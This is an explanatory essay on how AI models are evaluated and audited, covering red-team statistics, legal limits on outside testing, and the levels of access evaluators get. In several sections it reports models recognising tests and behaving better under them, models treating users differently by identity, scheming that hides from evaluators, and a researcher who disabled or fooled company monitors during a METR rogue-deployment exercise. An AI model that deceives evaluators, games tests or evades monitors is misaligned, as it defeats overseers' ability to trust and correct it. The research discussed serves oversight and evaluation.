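Evaluators can calculate how much the 500 refusals should change their minds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares how likely a result is if the model is too risky with how likely it is if the model is acceptable. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer once in 100 requests and an acceptable one once in 1,000. If the requests are independent, the chance of 500 refusals is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, for the risky model and 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, for the acceptable one. The 500 refusals therefore reduce the odds that the model is risky by a factor of about 92.

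The same 500 refusals are almost no evidence about rarer failures. If a risky model fails one time in 10,000 and a safe one fails one time in a million, an evaluator who started at even odds would still put the probability that the model is risky at about 49%. Rescoring or averaging the same answers cannot strengthen the evidence, so an evaluator can work out before a test whether it is large enough to be worth running.

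Attackers can also ask more than once. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The original study found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the 160 prompts described earlier when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model each prompt 50 times, on a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one compliant answer to 83% of them. They used a slightly different judge, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is still large.

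A frontier evaluator would conclude that the model's safeguards held against one attempt at each of the 500 requests, but not that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. To test for that knowledge, she would remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, much as Hong and colleagues switched off the filters for their laboratory trial.

### Why the model behaves as it does

Frontier evaluators increasingly want to explain a model's behaviour as well as record it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo Research wrote that it wanted to establish that a system shows a behaviour and to understand why. The same 500 refusals could come from a settled tendency to avoid harm, a habit of reacting to certain words, or the model recognising that it was being tested. Only the first would give an evaluator reason to expect the model to refuse other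 harmful requests. Some researchers try to tell these causes apart by looking for lies or hidden aims in a model's internal workings.

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish testing from deployment, together with a change in behaviour, such as acting more safely. It undermines the assumption that a model will behave with users as it did with testers. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real conversations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its measured failure rate would be 0.2%, and its chance of passing 500 tests without a failure would rise from about one in 24,000 to 37%. If it recognised every test, it would pass any number of them.

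Models have become good at recognising tests. A study by MATS and Apollo Research, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 data sets and found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. During tests, models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

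A model can recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently. However, Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

Jonnalagadda (2026), however, cites an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed sentences about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found only a limited effect on behaviour. The findings may differ because the researchers studied different models. A model may also be able to recognise a test without writing the thought down, in which case editing the text would change little. That would be a problem for evaluators, because much of what people know about deliberate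 underperformance comes from reading models' written reasoning, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* observes.

### Models that recognise the user

Transluce, the non-profit laboratory, studied a related ability in August 2026: recognising who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same questions under 280 identities and compared the answers. The design resembles auditors' paired tests and fictitious résumés. Each identity came with an email address and a note giving the user's name and job or employer, much as Claude's coding tool might store them. There were four groups of 70:

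- well-known people in AI, about a third of whom worked on safety;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes;
- invented members of the general public.

The model did four kinds of task, none of which depended on the user's identity. It predicted how it would act in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, graded another answer, and responded to borderline requests. Each task had about 100 items per identity.

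On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned more often before answering, by 4 points on the ethical dilemmas. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

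The differences were much larger for particular people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, the model showed 14 points more suspicion than it did towards the average member of the public and gave substantive help 13 points less often. A fairness researcher would recognise this as unequal treatment, although it affects individuals rather than a social group.

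Zhong and colleagues then compared how 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Newer models generally mentioned the user's identity less often in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, yet some of them still changed their behaviour significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%. When the researchers turned off Claude's reasoning, most of the effect on its confidence remained, so the written reasoning was not the main cause.

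The study probably overstates how often identity matters. Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect, which left out some tasks with more clear-cut answers. They chose the well-known AI people by hand and deliberately favoured safety researchers. They mostly measured models' self-descriptions and their judgments of others, which may not predict how the models perform on important work. The strongest effects also varied from model to model. Askell, for example, ranked only 45th on GLM-5.2.

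Even so, the results cast doubt on two common practices. Evaluators often use invented people and companies in their tests, so they would miss behaviour that only a real name triggers. A well-known safety researcher who tests a model under her own name may also see more cautious behaviour than the public does. An average shift of one or two points would rarely reverse a verdict, but evaluators can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal a larger shift.

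One response is to study models in ordinary use. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples do not help people anticipate problems. Samples of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they cannot show how a model would react to a situation that has not yet come up.

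### Whether to test a model, a system or a company

The groups also disagree about what they should be testing. A test of a model alone is relatively easy to repeat, and evaluators can use it to compare models before release. A test of a system in use also covers the instructions, tools and people around the model, but its results may not apply elsewhere. Evaluators can also examine a company's procedures, such as how it trains and monitors its models and how it responds when something goes wrong.

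Auditors have long argued for looking beyond the model. Vecchione and colleagues wanted audits of systems as people actually use them, and Selbst and colleagues warned fairness researchers not to leave out the institution that acts on a score. Frontier evaluators began by testing the model, but since 2025 they have been widening their scope.

In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would assess each AI company "as an entity" instead of focusing on single models. It tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), the companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment",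 a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. A test of a model alone could not have supported that conclusion, because opportunity depends on the company. To examine opportunity, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, as they could with a model that reasons in writing. On motive, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to artificial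 demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied partly on a collection of incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Some came from METR's own tests, and others came from public reports and the companies' private records, which are closer to the kind of evidence auditors use.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Second, many risks depend on a company's controls as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use. Third, evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

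Its proposed alternative resembles an audit in the strict sense, because evaluators check specific claims. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models that might work against it:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
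3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

In November 2026 Apollo Research announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four areas. Only the second area is about test results.

Evaluators who look at a company's procedures depend more on what the company tells them, and other researchers cannot easily repeat their work. As Mökander warns, a company with good procedures can still have a bad product. METR reduced that risk by testing the models as well as the safeguards around them.

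The three groups now agree more on this question, but they still tend to examine different organisations. METR and Apollo Research examine the companies that build frontier models, mainly to learn whether AI could escape those companies' control. Auditors often focus more on the organisations that use a system, such as Idaho's benefits office, where staff who heard appeals had no authority to question the formula. An evaluator working inside an AI developer would be unlikely to find that problem, however much access the developer allowed.

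## Testing without the company's permission

Auditors usually hold that a test should not depend on the goodwill of the organisation it examines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the reason with SABRE, a system that American Airlines owned and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the sorting to favour American's own flights. The first flight listed was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators required the owners of such systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

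A company with that kind of motive has little reason to let a tester in. If only companies with nothing to hide agree to tests, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. Netflix apparently did not object when a journalist catalogued its film categories, perhaps because it was proud of its recommendations. Permission also affects what testers study. Birhane and colleagues point out that external auditors choose their subjects according to the concerns of the people they serve.

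Testing without permission burdens other people. Studies that send out fictitious job applications deceive employers and waste their time, even when those employers treat everyone fairly. Sandvig and colleagues think this is acceptable only when the question is important enough. They contrast such studies with one from 2001, in which a Columbia business professor sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study customer service. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and the university.

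### Five ways to test a platform from outside

The older studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords or employers, none of whom mattered much individually. Online, a single company may handle almost all the searches in a country, so an auditor has to investigate that company and should expect it to resist. Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to investigate such a company.

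In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and read it. This could expose an explicit rule, such as one to always list the owner's products first. But companies treat their code as a trade secret, and publishing it could help spammers, so the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed showing it only to trusted experts. Even they might learn little, because a program's behaviour depends on its data and few programs contain a line that openly discriminates. Expert programmers who read the public part of Reddit's ranking code disagreed about what it did.

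A non-invasive user audit collects information from people who are using the platform normally. These users answer questions or, more reliably, share their search results through a browser extension. The company has less to object to because the researchers do nothing to the platform. The researchers learn what real people see, but they cannot easily learn why. If poorer users see worse job advertisements, the cause might be their income, their neighbourhood or what they searched for last week. Researchers also need a varied sample of users, some of whom will not want to share anything about their health or money.

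In a scraping audit, a program sends a site many requests and saves the responses. The journalist who studied Netflix used this method to count 76,897 categories of film. It works well for cataloguing public information, but the program does not behave like a user, so the results show little about how the site treats different people. Many sites also forbid automated collection, and one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that such collection was almost certainly illegal.

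In a sock puppet audit, researchers use programs to pose as users who differ in a trait such as race or income. Because they assign the trait at random, they can show that it caused a difference in treatment. They can also study traits that real users might not reveal, such as HIV status. But the method requires giving the platform false information, which creates legal risk, and enough fake accounts might change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

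A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people, who may be volunteers or workers hired through a site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They perform set tasks, such as searching for a particular phrase, and send in the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design because rules against automated use were unlikely to apply to a real person. They found it absurd that hiring a person to act like a program might be legal when using a program to act like a person was not. But paying enough people is expensive, and testers who pretend to be someone else still deceive the platform.

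### A sock puppet audit of a hiring site

Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned an audit of this kind to find out whether hiring sites rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), outlined their plan, which was to create fictitious job seekers, advertise fictitious jobs and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. With invented numbers, a test for racial bias could go as follows:

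1. The researchers write 200 pairs of profiles. The two profiles in a pair show equivalent education and experience.
2. For each pair, a coin toss decides which profile gets a name common among white Americans and which gets a name common among Black Americans.
3. The researchers advertise a fictitious job for each pair and ask the site to rank the candidates.
4. They record which of the two profiles ranks higher.

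If names make no difference, profiles with white-sounding names should rank higher in about 100 of the 200 pairs. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number typically varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A result of 124 would be 3.4 standard deviations above 100, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, less than once in 1,000 audits. A result of 110 would be much weaker evidence that names matter, since chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 18% of the time.

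The coin toss makes it very unlikely that one set of names went to better profiles, so with 124 pairs the researchers could conclude that the name affected the ranking on that site at that time. They would not know how, or whether employers hired fewer Black applicants as a result. New accounts also have no history, so the audit could miss bias that builds up as employers respond to a candidate over time.

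Wilson and Mislove planned to label every fake profile and advertisement as fake, to avoid wasting anyone's time. Both profiles in a pair would carry the label, so it could not easily explain a difference in how they were treated. But a company that searched for such labels could treat those accounts more fairly than others, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test.

### Computer-misuse law, terms of service and bans

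The researchers named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as sites they might test. They acknowledged that creating fake accounts would break the sites' terms of service, and feared it might also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has been given. If a site's terms determine what access is authorised, an auditor who lies on a profile could be prosecuted. In 2016 Wilson, Mislove, Sandvig, another researcher and a journalism organisation challenged the law in court.

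In March 2020 the court ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. The court reasoned that these terms are often long, unclear and subject to change, so they do not give people fair warning of what could send them to prison. It also worried that a broader reading would let website owners decide what counts as a crime, and it applied the rule that judges should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. It did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protected the research, and noted that someone who breaks a site's terms might still be liable in a civil suit.

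The researchers' lawyers appealed even though they had won, because one trial judge's opinion did not bind prosecutors, according to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the justices held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also ruled in favour of a company that scraped public data. These decisions make prosecution for an ordinary audit much less likely than it seemed in 2014. However, the *Sandvig* court left open whether a researcher would break the law by visiting a public site after receiving a letter from the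 company ordering them to stay away.

The Ninth Circuit narrowed the Act's reach again in August 2026, in a dispute over an AI agent that the AI company Perplexity had built to act for its users on Amazon's website. The court lifted an order against Perplexity because the users, not the company, were accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but stresses that it is narrow. By the same reasoning, an auditor who gives volunteers a data-collecting browser extension might not be accessing the site herself. But the judges limited their decision to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The legal scholar Eric Goldman asked whether that leaves the users exposed. If so, an auditor could protect herself and still put her volunteers at risk.

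Civil suits remain a threat. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped public posts to study hate speech. The company claimed that the research broke its terms and cost it millions of dollars in advertising, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's case when they heard arguments on 30 September 2026, but the Knight Institute lists the decision as pending. Even if the non-profit wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself, and few small organisations can afford such a long legal defence.

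A company can also close a researcher's account without going to court, and none of these rulings gives the researcher a right to get it back.

### Researcher access in Europe

The European Union has given some researchers a legal right to data, so that they need not rely on a platform's goodwill. Before the Digital Services Act, according to Ireland's media regulator in Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), access depended on what platforms chose to offer. Article 40 of the Act covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It provides two routes:

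- Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the company directly for data that is already public.
- Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator for non-public data, which might include how a platform profiles its users.

The second route has many conditions. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, listed them. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work and study a "systemic" risk, such as harm to elections or minors. They also need detailed plans for protecting the data and must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. Under these rules, a newsroom such as ProPublica could not apply by itself.

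Regulators had received 49 applications under Article 40(4) by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any. The EU adopted the detailed rules only in 2025, so the lack of approvals may reflect a slow start more than a permanent failure.

Researchers have more experience with requests for public data, and much of it has been bad. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites reports of opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Platforms also decide which account types and historical records to include, so researchers may receive something different from what users see. An auditor who relies only on this data could miss the posts that caused a harm. The Commission has begun to enforce the obligation by fining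 X and accepting commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

Under Article 40, researchers who want non-public data need a regulator's permission instead of the company's. This makes them more independent, but Article 40 doesn't give them a right to run experiments, so a researcher who wants to create fake job seekers still has to consider the site's terms. Weller recommended combining official access with scraping and data that users donate.

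In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Act has no category for AI services, but ChatGPT now includes search. The listing lets researchers use Article 40 to seek data about a product built on general-purpose models.

### A safe harbour for testing general-purpose models

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the leading models require an account and that their answers, unlike posts on many social networks, are not visible to the public. This gives developers more control over who can study their models without permission, an obstacle that auditors of search engines did not face. The terms of service also prohibited much of what a safety test involves, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards.

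Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of them, an artist, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. The company repeatedly suspended the artist without explanation, and such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees. The evidence came largely from informal discussions among people who do this research, and the paper withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. This evidence shows that suspensions happened but not how often, and it doesn't cover people who were too worried to start such research.

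The paper proposed two voluntary commitments for companies. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test only permitted systems, respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. The second was a technical safe harbour, under which companies would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if they did.

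Longpre and colleagues argued that criminals would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers, because legal protection would depend on what a person had actually done, which a court could examine afterwards. Later review works less well for decisions about blocking accounts, because a company that sees a user asking about weapons has to decide at once. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Researchers would then need permission again, but from an institution with less to lose from a bad result than the company.

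The value of any safe harbour also depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's existing policies left that decision to the companies and covered only traditional security problems, such as account break-ins. A company's promise also could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which is a risk for people who test whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures.

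### Reporting flaws

By 2025 the same researchers were also concerned with what happens after an outsider finds a problem. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a paper they wrote with 32 others. Researchers often do not know what to report or to whom, and many companies offer only an email address. Some researchers therefore report nothing, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards on rival companies' models too.

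Their scheme begins with a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also estimate how often it occurs for relevant prompts, so that a developer can tell a common failure from a single odd reply. Companies would pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected organisation, including companies that build apps on the model, and, after a delay, to the public.

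Under this scheme, auditors could still begin a test without the developer's consent, but they would have less freedom over when to publish. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit the same day, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model treats one group of users worse, since those users might want to know immediately.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of the protection was still ambiguous. Leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, few had kept the promise.

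In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms and to support researchers if somebody else sues (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, so a shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model could not authorise tests of that model.

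The largest developers have preferred to choose their testers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions their work, which takes some of them as little as five to ten hours a year.

### Unreleased models and withdrawn access

Frontier evaluators' more basic objection to relying on outsiders is that a safe harbour would not let anyone test a model before its release. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to released systems. By Apollo Research's account, the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before the public could have used the model, so outsiders could not have caught it with sock puppets.

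Outsiders also cannot see how a company trained its model or which safeguard stopped a request. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that when a model fails to answer, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused, or the interface may have cut off the reply. The cause matters because a thief who stole the weights would not face the company's filter. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since researchers can run them on their own computers without risking an account. But the licence for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

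Auditors reply that a company can withdraw an invitation. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free access to its research data in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to study its platforms, in 2024. Invitations may also go to the well connected. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes.

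The reply gives regulators a reason not to rely on invited testers alone, because a company could stop working with them after a critical report. It does not solve the problem of unreleased models, but once a model is public, outsiders can repeat some of an invited evaluator's tests and check the conclusions, if the company lets them keep their accounts.

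## How much inside access a test needs

Outsiders who test a public product see only what any customer can see. Frontier evaluators often ask for much more, including a model's weights and records of how the company trained it. Companies resist, since these are among their most valuable secrets. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Three of the paper's 21 authors worked at Apollo Research. At the time, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box.

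### The case for looking inside

The argument starts from the fact that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can find a failure with one query, but they can't rule failures out with any finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions. They can easily miss rare failures, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves.

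When testers find a failure, they can learn little about its cause from queries alone. Asking the model is unreliable, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached an answer. A developer who cannot locate the fault may just train the model on the examples that failed, which can leave the underlying problem in place. A developer who knows the test in advance can also correct the model's behaviour only on the test cases.

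Casper and colleagues argue that inside access allows better methods. With the weights, a tester can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output. The tester can use it to guide the search for inputs that make the model fail, where a black-box tester might have to search blindly. Testers can also alter the model's activations directly, since some failures are easier to trigger that way than through text. Or they can fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its safety training hides, because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training.

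Inside access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably has no basis for treating the two groups differently.

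The paper also asks for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Such access helps auditors choose their tests and trace faults to the decisions behind them. For example, researchers who examined widely used training data found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The last premise is that companies can manage the risk of leaks. They can let auditors run any analysis through a controlled interface that doesn't allow them to copy the weights. Auditors could develop their methods on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Companies could also admit auditors to secure rooms, much as nuclear sites admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 of them. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because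 AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and should get deeper access whenever people want closer scrutiny.

The premise about queries is sound, but the problem it describes remains even with inside access. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can yet explain everything a large model computes, so a white-box tester can miss things too. The politics example is also less promising than it looks. A capable model will usually represent what a user has just said about himself whether or not it panders to him, so finding that information inside the model doesn't show pandering. A classifier that finds nothing may just be a poor classifier. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. That work required white-box access only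 to the open models.

### Levels of access

Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, divided access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Time can matter as much as the other two. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong, which helps them avoid both missing a danger and overstating one.

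Charnock and colleagues combine the first two parts into three levels, which they believe correspond to different standards of "appropriate" access in a European code of practice:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in capability |
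| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Grey-box access gives a tester some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Those probabilities make measurements of ability more precise, but a tester can also use them to work out the model's size and design.

Even the lowest level of access can go well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues classify access as black-box even when an evaluator can query a version of the model that never refuses, with the safety filters off, and read its written reasoning. This evaluator can learn far more about dangerous abilities than an ordinary customer can. Two reports of "black-box" tests may therefore describe very different investigations.

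The levels give companies and evaluators a shared shorthand, but they are based on existing literature and expert discussions, and nobody has shown that an evaluator at AL2 reaches better conclusions than one at AL1. They also combine kinds of access that the paper had usefully separated. An auditor investigating a benefits formula might need every document about its design but no access to a neural network, and none of the three levels describes that combination.

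### Testing before the model is finished

Apollo Research argued in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, that even complete access to a finished model may come too late. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) had explained why for one danger, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

By this account, a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if it limits its misbehavior to situations where it can get away with it, and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict how it would act in other situations. Testers might still catch an earlier version, before the model had learned to hide its aims or before training had removed the visible signs of scheming. The case for earlier access therefore depends on whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. Apollo Research thinks this is likely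 but says it is very uncertain.

It proposes three ways to examine a training run, which require different kinds of access:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run the tests and return the results, but an evaluator who runs them herself can follow up on anything odd.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator examines the training examples, the tasks and rewards, and records of the model's attempts. These can show whether training actually rewarded the model for scheming, which tests of saved versions cannot establish.
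- In a process review, the developer shares a log of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

The log matters because a series of sensible fixes can hide a problem. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains it on examples of nicer reasoning. After many rounds, the reasoning may look harmless even though the model's aims haven't changed. An evaluator who saw only the finished model, or even all the training data, might not realise how often the developer had intervened.

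Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a sentence, such as a clever design choice. A company can protect bulk data by keeping all the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Evaluators can remember a short secret, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. The company and the evaluators could start with an old training run, where a leak would matter less. Evaluators can work while training continues, so they need not delay a release.

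Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them. It admits that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access, and that evaluators can hardly learn how without it. Still, frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

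A model tested early still needs testing later. The AI Security Institute suggests testing a model when it surpasses the previous best during training, and again after release when the developer adds tools or outsiders discover new ways to use it.

### Starting from the question

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask how little access an auditor can work with. They compare four things a company might reveal: the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the model without its weights, and the trained model itself.

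The first three can expose bad decisions. Around 2017, part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally spread emotional content. An auditor who saw that rule might have made the company justify it. But the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the trained model to learn what it does. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. *Auditing AI*, an earlier essay by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compared such access to crash-testing a car and judged it "more than enough" in many cases.

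To decide what else an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor expresses the rule as a quantity g that must not exceed zero. If a hiring tool may select two groups at rates that differ by at most η, the quantity is:

g = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

The auditor must then choose whether to presume that the tool complies or that it doesn't until the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose η is 5 percentage points, and the tool selects 30% of one group and 22% of the other, a gap of 8 points. With 200 applicants in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points, so the auditor would have to pass the tool under the first presumption and fail it under the second. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the range narrows to about 6.6 to 9.4 points, and the tool fails under either presumption without anyone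 having to look inside it.

The presumption also affects what companies are willing to share. If auditors presume compliance, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible, because weak evidence cannot overturn the presumption. If they presume a violation, the employer has a reason to provide enough data to clear itself. New York City's hiring law calls for statistically significant audits but does not specify which presumption to use. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access to apply the law, because the law concerns the tool's effects. They say auditors still need suitable data on applicants. An audit of whether a model has "unlearned" somebody's personal data might require more access.

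Cen and Alur's position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. They accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or explain a decision to the person it harmed. But they put more weight on having a standard test that works on many systems, which is difficult if auditors must adapt their methods to each model's inner workings.

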